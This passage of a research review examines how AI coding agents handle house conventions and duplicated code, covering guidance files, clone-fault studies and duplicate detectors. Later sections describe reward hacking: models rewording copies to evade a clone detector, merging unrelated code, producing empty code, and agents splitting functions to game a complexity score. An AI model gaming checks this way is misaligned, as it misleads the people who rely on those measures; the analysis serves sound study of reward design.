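| Rust: snake_case | 77.9% | 66.0% |
| Rust: average length | 16.5 characters | 12.7 characters |
| Java: camelCase | 85.6% | 77.8% |
| Java: average length | 14.5 characters | 11.8 characters |

The projects that mention AI use more of whichever naming pattern is already common in their language, but longer names could explain part of this. A function called `clean` counts as neither snake_case nor camelCase because it is a single word, while `clean_phone` counts as snake_case. If AI tools add words to names, the share of snake_case rises even if no one switches from another convention. Xu and colleagues also put single lower-case words in a separate category, so longer names could explain part of their trend too.

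Tamura and Tsugawa also measured how much naming styles differ between projects. Among Python projects, the average difference was 19.7% smaller for those created in the third quarter of 2025 than for those created in early 2023. The timing fits the spread of AI tools, but the comparison can't show that they caused the change. Local habits also persisted in five of the six languages, where projects whose owners were close together in a network of collaborators still had more similar naming styles.

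Both studies compare projects with each other, and neither checks whether a new name fits the names around it. They support the claim that AI-written code is more uniform than human code across projects, but they don't show whether it is more consistent within a single project.

### What happened when agents extended an existing application

Design conventions are hard to count, so a detailed account of a single job is useful. Doernenburg (2026), in *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, describes adding GitLab support to CCMenu, a Mac application that shows whether software builds have succeeded. CCMenu already supported GitHub, so he pointed the agent to three of the GitHub files and asked for GitLab equivalents. He tried this first with Windsurf and Claude Sonnet 3.5, and later with Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

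The agents reproduced the broad structure well. Even Windsurf, with the weaker model, correctly handled GitLab's use of "project" for what GitHub calls a repository. The trouble was in the details. Requests to either service can include an access token but usually don't need one, and the existing code marks the token as optional with a question mark. Windsurf's version left it out:

```swift
// Existing GitHub code
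func requestForWorkflows(owner: String, repository: String, token: String?) -> URLRequest

// New GitLab code
func requestForGroupProjects(group: String, token: String) -> URLRequest
```

The next piece of code had no token to pass, so it didn't compile. When Doernenburg gave Windsurf the error message, it changed the call to pass an empty string instead. That compiled, but the application now had two ways to represent a missing token, and every other call would have needed the same change. Adding one question mark to the new function would have fixed the error and kept the convention.

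The agent also wrote new code to build web addresses in several places, although CCMenu already had functions for this. The new code often lacked an option to change the base address for testing. This closely resembles the problem with `clean_phone_number`. Doernenburg writes that the agent "forgot" the existing functions, but it's unclear from his account whether it had read them.

He calls the trial an anecdote, and both models are old by late-2026 standards. The newer one needed less correction, and he now uses Claude Code regularly. The token mistake is still informative because the agent had an example to copy. In *Precedent or Intent?*, agents almost always followed a pattern that every similar feature shared. Agents may be good at copying a visible pattern as a whole but less reliable with a small detail whose purpose isn't obvious.

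Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, collected 184 written design rules about which parts of a program may import which, and checked 7,480 later commits against them. Commits with signs of an agent broke a rule 0.29% of the time, compared with 0.16% for other commits. But there were only 14 violations in total, four or five of them in the agent group, and about two fewer in that group would have made the rates equal. Forbidden imports seem to be rare whoever writes the code. An import check also wouldn't detect rebuilt web addresses or a missing call to `save_contact()`.

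### How written instructions reach the model

Developers can write their conventions into a project's guidance files, such as `CLAUDE.md`, which Claude Code reads, or `AGENTS.md`, which many agents read. These files contain ordinary text, often a list of the main folders, commands for building and testing, and rules for writing code. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), 74.4% of repositories with such files have at least one rule about code conventions and quality. Some rules require the agent to look at existing code first. One in *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025) requires it to follow the patterns of the code it is editing, even where general style guides differ. Other rules cover what a linter could enforce, such as the two-space indentation rule that adk-python's file included.

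The way a convention reaches the model affects how much weight the model gives it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, explain that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex put the guidance file in a user message, as an instruction. The model sees existing code later, as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output, so that text hidden in a web page or file can't take control of an agent. As a side effect, models also give a written rule priority over the code it is supposed to describe.

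To test this, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the guidance file and the code disagreed. For example, the file might require `print` for status messages while every module used a logger. They used 16 kinds of convention, each in both directions, so a model's own preferences couldn't explain the result. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT‑6 Sol then added a feature to each project:

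| | Choices matching the file | Choices matching the code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 86.4% | 7.5% |
| Codex | 93.9% | 0.8% |

Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final message in 79 of 80 runs, but its code usually followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. So a clear written rule can change an agent's design choices, even when the rule is out of date.

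Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's guidance file telling the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicts with the documentation. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting old modules.

Telling an agent to trust existing code would be a mistake in some projects. Ghimire and Damian found that 18% of the import rules were already broken on the day someone wrote them, usually by older code. Many such rules describe an architecture the team wants but doesn't have. If a team is replacing a library and writes "do not import `moment`", an agent told to trust existing code might keep importing it. Xu and Wu tested only cases where the file was outdated, so they didn't test how agents would handle a migration. A team would do better to state which rules describe current practice and which describe a change in progress.

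### Do agents follow the rules in real projects?

Results from real projects are less impressive. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, used a language model to extract instructions from guidance files and write a script to check each one. They could test 2,053 instructions on agents' later commits. Agents always followed 54.4% of them and never followed 37.3%, and average compliance was 59.8%. Compliance averaged 63.6% for instructions about implementation details, which include coding conventions. It averaged 38.2% for those about architecture, but there were only 40 of them, and the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

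The 37.3% figure is probably too high. When Voria and colleagues checked 94 scripts by hand, 27 didn't implement their instruction correctly. The most common fault was treating an example as a requirement. If a rule used `normalize_phone` as an example, a script might check every commit for a function of that name, so an agent could follow the rule and still fail every check.

Many scripts also handle irrelevant commits badly. About 62% return a pass when a commit contains nothing the rule applies to, so the other 38% presumably return a failure. Voria and colleagues filter commits by file type, but a rule about database errors could still be checked against any commit that changes a Python file. Faulty passes and failures may partly cancel out in the average, but they make the split between "always" and "never" look sharper than it is. Half of the instructions had at most three relevant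 commits, which also exaggerates the split.

The study also did not compare the same projects with and without instructions. Some agents might have followed the conventions anyway by copying nearby code. Ghimire and Damian cite research by Cai and colleagues that comes closer to such a comparison. After 160 changes to rule files, the affected code followed the rules more often than before.

### Guidance files rarely help agents pass tests

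Controlled experiments have mostly measured whether agents complete a task, and here the results are close to zero. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four agents with and without guidance files:

| Guidance file | Tasks | Change in success rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 300 from popular projects | −0.5% | 0.87 |
| Written by a model | 138 from less-known projects | −2% | 0.37 |
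| Written by developers | The same 138 | +2.4% | 0.21 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. Files written by a model raised costs by 20% to 23%, and files written by developers raised them by up to 19%. Overviews of the repository didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner, so a list of folders may not prevent duplicated helpers.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no benefit, whether two agents received the whole file at the start or looked up parts of it as needed. It attributes the agents' failures to an inability to implement the solution rather than a lack of knowledge about the project. The effect on running time and token use is less settled. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) linked context files to 28.6% less running time and 16.6% fewer tokens, according to Voria and colleagues' summary.

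These null results are weak evidence about house style, because a test usually passes whether the code uses a project's logger or `print`. Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents did act on specific instructions. Agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the guidance file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. This may partly be because projects that mention `uv` are more likely to need it, but agents also used more project-specific tools with a guidance file than without one on the same tasks. A short rule that names the function to call therefore seems more promising than a description of the whole codebase. This fits RepoReuse, where listing functions and encouraging their use more than doubled reuse.

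### Unusual conventions are the harder test

The same habit can make code more uniform across projects and cause it to drift from the house style of some of them. A model that nearly always writes long snake_case names will make Python projects more alike, and its code will fit most of them. In a project with different conventions, the same names break house style. Averages over many repositories mostly reflect projects with ordinary conventions, so they could hide poor adherence in unusual ones.

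A model has fewer defaults for design conventions, because it can't learn one company's rule about `save_contact()` from public code. Its code should therefore drift most often from conventions that are specific to one project and have few visible examples. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same task in matched repositories that differ only in how unusual the convention is and how many examples of it the code contains.

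## When is duplication a fault, and can an automatic check tell?

Few projects have a written rule for when two similar functions should become one. Some copies cause bugs but others are good engineering, so a useful check has to do more than find similar code, especially if developers want to train models on its results.

### How often do copies lead to bugs?

*Do Code Clones Matter?* (Juergens, Deissenboeck and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2009) looked for clones that had become inconsistent, for example because a developer had fixed a bug in only one copy. The study covered three C# systems at the reinsurer Munich Re, a 17-year-old Cobol system at a life insurer and an open-source Java system.

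Their detector ignored differences in names and constants and allowed a few statements to differ. After removing false matches by hand, the researchers showed the inconsistent clones to each system's developers, who judged whether each difference was intentional and, if not, whether it was a fault. If the developers couldn't tell, the researchers counted the difference as intentional and harmless.

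| | Groups of clones |
|---|---|
| All | 1,427 |
| Inconsistent | 724 |
| Inconsistent by accident | 203 |
| Faulty | 107 |

About half of the accidental differences were faults. Of these 107, 17 could crash the program or lose data, and another 44 caused wrong behaviour that users could see. In the Java system, someone had added a check for missing data to one copy of a display function but not to the other, which could still crash. The phone functions have the same kind of fault, because only `normalize_phone` got the `00` fix.

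The Cobol system had the lowest rates, with 10% of its inconsistent groups accidental and 3% faulty. Its maintainers routinely search for copies of any code they work on, which probably helps. But the developers rated only 68 of its 151 inconsistent groups, and the 10% appears to have been calculated by dividing 15 accidental groups by all 151. If all 15 were among the 68, the accidental rate for the rated groups would be 22%.

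A later study of three Java systems, *On the Relationship of Inconsistent Software Clones and Faults* (2016), found faults in 17% of Type 3 clones but reported only a weak link between the two. Developers had changed most of the clones together, and so had fixed half of the faults consistently. Interviews suggested that in two cases they knew about the copies. The danger seems to depend on whether the person who changes one copy knows about the other. An agent's reimplementation is risky because often nobody knows that it duplicates existing code.

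These studies don't show how many faults the systems would have had with shared code. Juergens and colleagues found 48 faults per thousand inconsistent lines, but they compared this with a typical range of 0.1 to 50 from other software, not with the rest of the same systems. They also ignored C# and Java clones shorter than ten statements, so their figures don't cover small helpers like the phone function.

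### Copies that engineers make on purpose

*“Cloning considered harmful” considered harmful* (Kapser and Godfrey, 2008) describes eleven patterns of cloning, many of them sensible. In one pattern, developers copy a whole file so that the two versions can change separately. Linux developers did this with `NCR5380.c`, a driver for a family of disk controllers, when they needed a driver for Atari hardware. Editing the original could have broken it for older devices, which are difficult to test. They later copied the Atari version for Sun computers.

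Banks clone code for a similar reason. If they change a shared function, they have to test everything that depends on it, whereas a change to a copy affects only one system. Kapser and Godfrey also cite a study of a web application in which removing duplication made the code much smaller, but a single change then required testing far more of the system.

They classified the clones in the Apache web server and the Gnumeric spreadsheet and judged that as many as 71% could be good for maintainability. They call this assessment subjective, since they mostly had to infer the developers' reasons from the code. The figure also comes from two established projects that people wrote before 2008, so it isn't an estimate for agents' code.

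The Linux developers named the original file in each copy, so anyone who fixes a bug in one driver can find the others. `clean_phone_number` has no such note, and an agent that never found the helper couldn't have written the note. *Sometimes, cloning is a sound design decision!* (Godfrey and Kapser, 2021) recommends considering the developer's intent, the likely risk and any safeguards before refactoring a clone.

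A practical test is whether a change to one copy should usually be made to the other too. The two American phone functions should change together because the company wants one format for all its numbers, but systems that a bank deliberately keeps separate may not need to. The answer depends on what the business will want later, which the code may not show.

### Would duplication matter if agents did the maintenance?

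Duplicated code is hard for people to maintain partly because they forget where the copies are. An agent can search a repository in seconds and edit ten copies almost as easily as one. If agents did all the maintenance, duplication might cause far fewer problems, and shared code might even be the greater risk, since one mistake in it affects every caller.

This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the agent finds every copy. In the search benchmarks, agents missed about a third of the relevant files, and an overlooked copy may not make any test fail. Ma and colleagues also point out that duplicates leave more code for a person or agent to read in every later session.

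Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026), in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, tested whether code that is hard for people is also hard for models. They took 5,000 Python solutions to programming contests, each between 60 and 120 lines long. They scored them with CodeHealth, a measure from 1 to 10 of how easily people can understand code, and called a file healthy if it scored at least 9. Models then refactored the files, and tests showed whether the programs still worked. These are the shares of files that the models broke:

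| | Healthy | Unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Code, with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% |

Gemma, Qwen and three other medium-sized models broke healthy files about 15% to 30% less often than unhealthy ones. The differences for Sonnet and Claude Code were not statistically significant. Claude Code broke healthy files 27% less often, but it refactored only 1,000 files, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 59% less often to 31% more often. The experiment therefore can't show whether unhealthy code affects strong agents.

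The study also didn't isolate duplication. CodeHealth combines 25 kinds of problem in Python, and the five most common in these files concerned nesting, complexity and functions with too many arguments. Each program was a single file, so none could duplicate a helper elsewhere in a project. Borg and Tornhill work for CodeScene, which sells the software that calculates the score, but they report that simple rules based on CodeHealth, file length and the model's uncertainty predicted which refactorings would fail little better than guessing. The study supports the view that poor structure makes work harder for smaller models, but it is weak evidence about the harm duplicates cause.

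### Four kinds of check on the phone example

Suppose the company also has `normalize_spanish_phone`, a copy of `normalize_phone` with the constants changed for Spain. Keeping the two separate is reasonable because the countries' rules differ, though the developer could have moved the shared handling of extensions into a helper. A good check would flag `clean_phone_number` and accept the Spanish function.

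| Check | `clean_phone_number` | `normalize_spanish_phone` |
|---|---|---|
| Token matching, ignoring names and constants | Misses it | Flags it |
| Embedding similarity | Probably flags it | Probably flags it |
| Comparing calls with a reference solution | Flags it | Accepts it |
| A judge who sees both functions | Probably flags it | Accepts it, if the judge knows the rules differ |

Token matching gets both cases wrong. jscpd, the tool that Mao and colleagues used to compare AI-generated and human code, uses the Rabin–Karp algorithm, which converts each run of tokens into a number to find identical runs without comparing every pair. According to *jscpd skill*, a set of instructions for agents that use the tool, jscpd ignores matches shorter than 50 tokens by default. `clean_phone_number` has only about 40 tokens, and the longest run it shares with the helper is about 17. Lowering the limit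 to 30 wouldn't help, and lowering it to 15 would produce many trivial matches. The Spanish function has more than 70 tokens, nearly all of them the same as the helper's, so a detector that ignores names and constants would match it.

Token matching is still good at finding copied text. In the study by Juergens and colleagues, on average 96% of exact matches and 83% of inconsistent ones were real clones.

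Embedding similarity, the basis of the Max Redundancy Score, is more likely to catch `clean_phone_number`. But the Spanish function resembles the helper more closely, so it might well score higher. In that case, any cut-off that flagged `clean_phone_number`, the avoidable duplicate, would also flag the Spanish function.

Zhu and Guo (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, show that detectors can get better at finding reworded copies. They studied skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. Their detector combines several measures of similarity. On 300 labelled pairs, its recall for Type 4 clones was 4.2 times that of a text-matching method.

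*Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026) warns that similarity scores alone don't establish cloning. Its researchers checked samples of pairs at different similarity levels by hand to find out how often each level reflected real copying. A company could calibrate a detector on its own code the same way, but it would still have to decide which clones to merge.

RepoReuse compares the generated code's calls with those in a reference solution. This gives the right answer in both cases if the reference calls `normalize_phone` for American numbers and not for Spanish ones. But ordinary programming tasks don't come with a reference solution, so someone has to write one. RepoReuse's separate test for reimplementation would probably skip the phone helper because the helper calls too few other functions.

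A person or a model can judge what the two functions are for, which the other checks can't do directly. But the judge needs to see both functions, and even people who know a system can struggle. In the study by Juergens and colleagues, some of the developers had to ask coworkers, and the original Cobol developers were no longer available. Models can also be biased. Kadam cites evidence that the length of an answer distorts their ratings.

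Teams can record which clones they have accepted so that a tool doesn't report them again. Agent Skills' *Code Clone Assistant* reads a list of accepted clones from a project's guidance file. In its example, a detector finds two clones in successive versions of an experiment's database query. The assistant reports neither as a problem, partly because a shared query would make the old experiments harder to reproduce. The automatic check gives a sensible result there because a person has already recorded that the duplication is intentional.

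### Why not check whether the functions behave alike?

A check that compared behaviour wouldn't depend on how the code looks. But by Rice's theorem, no program can make this comparison correctly for every pair of functions, and the phone helper can show why. Suppose someone had written a program `same(f, g)` that always gave the right answer. For any program `task` that only performs a calculation, we could write:

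```python
def wrapped(raw):
    task()
    return normalize_phone(raw)
```

`wrapped` returns the same value as `normalize_phone` if `task` finishes, and never returns if `task` runs forever. So `same(wrapped, normalize_phone)` would show whether `task` finishes.

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run forever. If such a checker existed, we could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then runs forever if the answer is "finishes" and stops if the answer is "runs forever", so either answer would be wrong.

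This rules out a method that works for all functions, but many pairs are easy to compare. A tool could run both phone functions on a thousand numbers and would soon find that they treat extensions differently. If it counted only equivalent functions as duplicates, it would then accept `clean_phone_number` because of that difference, even though the difference is a bug.

Exact equivalence doesn't prove that two functions should be merged, either:

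```python
def late_fee(amount):
    return amount * 0.05

def loyalty_discount(amount):
    return amount * 0.05
```

These functions return the same result for every input, but one contains a rule about late payments and the other a rule about regular customers. If a developer merged them and the company later raised its late fee to 6%, the discount would rise too. Under Thomas's definition of DRY, the two functions represent different pieces of knowledge, and the matching 5% is a coincidence.

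### How many flags would be right?

Even an accurate detector can produce many false alarms if avoidable duplicates are rare. As an illustration, suppose that 5% of new functions are avoidable duplicates. A detector flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of all other functions alone (its specificity). Among 2,000 new functions:

- 100 are avoidable duplicates, and the detector flags 90 of them.
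- 1,900 are not, and the detector flags 95 of them by mistake.

Only 90 of the 185 flags are right, or 49%. In general, if $p$ is the share of avoidable duplicates, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{sp}{sp + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

The result depends heavily on $p$:

| Avoidable duplicates among new functions | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
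| 5% | 49% |
| 20% | 82% |

These inputs are invented, and the true share of avoidable duplicates in agents' code is unknown. If that share were 5%, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.5% for nine in ten of its flags to be right.

A specificity of 95% may be optimistic, because flagging a justified clone counts as a false alarm here. If 71% of a project's clones were beneficial, as Kapser and Godfrey thought possible in Apache and Gnumeric, and a detector flagged every clone and nothing else, only 29% of its flags would be correct.

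The same detector could be useful to a reviewer, who would find 90 of the 100 duplicates by checking 185 functions instead of 2,000. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of the reviewer's time, but it does more harm when nobody checks the flags before a model trains on them.

### Duplicate checks as training labels and rewards

If developers used the detector's flags as labels, about half of the "avoidable duplicate" labels would be wrong. These mistakes would follow a pattern, so more data would not compensate for them as it could for random mistakes. If the detector often flags tests with a similar structure, or parallel functions for different countries, a model trained on its labels would learn to avoid such code even when it is appropriate. Most reimplementations that look different from the original, like `clean_phone_number`, would be labelled as good.

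Using the detector as a reward creates another problem, because a model can learn to reword a copy until the detector misses it. Suppose a solution earns 1 for passing its tests and loses 0.1 if the detector flags it. Solutions that call the helper pass 95% of the time, since the agent sometimes misreads what the helper returns, and solutions with their own version pass 97% of the time. The detector catches 90% of close copies but only 10% of reworded ones. With these invented numbers, the average rewards are:

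| Solution | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Calls the helper | 0.95 |
| Copies the helper closely | 0.97 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.88 |
| Copies the helper and rewords it | 0.97 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.96 |

Training would favour the reworded copy. The clone count would fall, but the duplication would remain in a form that is harder to find. Raising the penalty to 0.3 would make calling the helper the best choice again (0.95 against 0.94), but it would also triple the deduction for every false alarm.

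A model could also lower the clone count by combining unrelated code into one helper. It might replace `late_fee` and `loyalty_discount` with a function called `five_percent`, or write one long `format_value(value, kind)` with branches for phone numbers, prices and dates. A clone detector would report less duplication, even though the code had become harder to change safely.

Nobody seems to have published a test of a reward for avoiding duplicates, but similar rewards have gone wrong. One led Yao and colleagues' model to produce empty code. Kadam's review also found fixes that satisfied a code-checking tool but not human reviewers.

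Kadam then compared two ways of using such a tool. In one, the model revised its code after receiving the tool's warnings. In the other, the model wrote several solutions, and a separate program ranked them using the warnings and chose the best. With the same number of model calls, revision was clearly better only at reducing the warnings. For every model tested, an AI judge rated the revised code lower than the code chosen by ranking.

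Rewards for quality can work, though. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) compared a model trained with a reward that combined several measures of code quality with one trained without it. In a blind comparison, human experts preferred the code from the model trained with the quality reward, and its answers were correct at least as often. A broad reward may be harder to exploit than a single count, but the experiment measured quality as a whole, so it doesn't show what a penalty for clones would do.

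### Duplicate checks while the agent works

An agent can also run a duplicate check as a tool and use the results to choose what to refactor. This requires no training, and the agent can ignore a false alarm after reading both functions. PHP Architect recommends giving agents jscpd so that they remove copied code before the developer sees the change.

Andrey Kucherenko, who created jscpd in 2013, has added features for AI assistants. His launch statement, on hunted.space's *jscpd* page, describes a server that lets assistants run the check and a compact report that uses about 79% fewer tokens. He also added a skill that teaches agents to run the tool and refactor what it finds. The statement gives no figures on whether agents leave less duplication with these features.

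Kucherenko, writing on HackerNoon as akucherenko, reported an average duplication of 7.98% in 49 "vibe-coded" projects, which people had built largely by prompting AI. He compares this with an industry benchmark of 3% to 5%, but Marchezan and colleagues found 6.4% in the median Java project in 2021, using a different tool. Kucherenko found much more duplication, 30% to 40%, in libraries of skills that teach agents how to code. Most of it was instructions and style templates repeated for different agent platforms. If each platform needs its own copy, an agent that merged them could break the library.

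The closest measured trial concerns complexity rather than duplication. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), agents received feedback on structural erosion, which Orlanski and colleagues define as how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in functions that are already complex. Erosion fell, but agents can lower the score by splitting a large function into pieces without simplifying the logic.

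To measure this effect, the researchers took every eligible function that a program used only once and put its code back where the program called it, for agents both with and without the feedback. Only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained for three models on SlopCodeBench, and 3% to 46% remained on a second benchmark, Commit0. Much of the gain therefore came from moving code into single-use functions, which does change the code's structure but isn't the simplification that the score seems to show.

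The researchers also hid some measures from the agents. One of these, verbosity, improved for the same three models on SlopCodeBench. Verbosity includes cloned lines, so the agents may have duplicated less code without any feedback about clones. But wordy code makes up most of the score, so the improvement could also have come from less wordy code.
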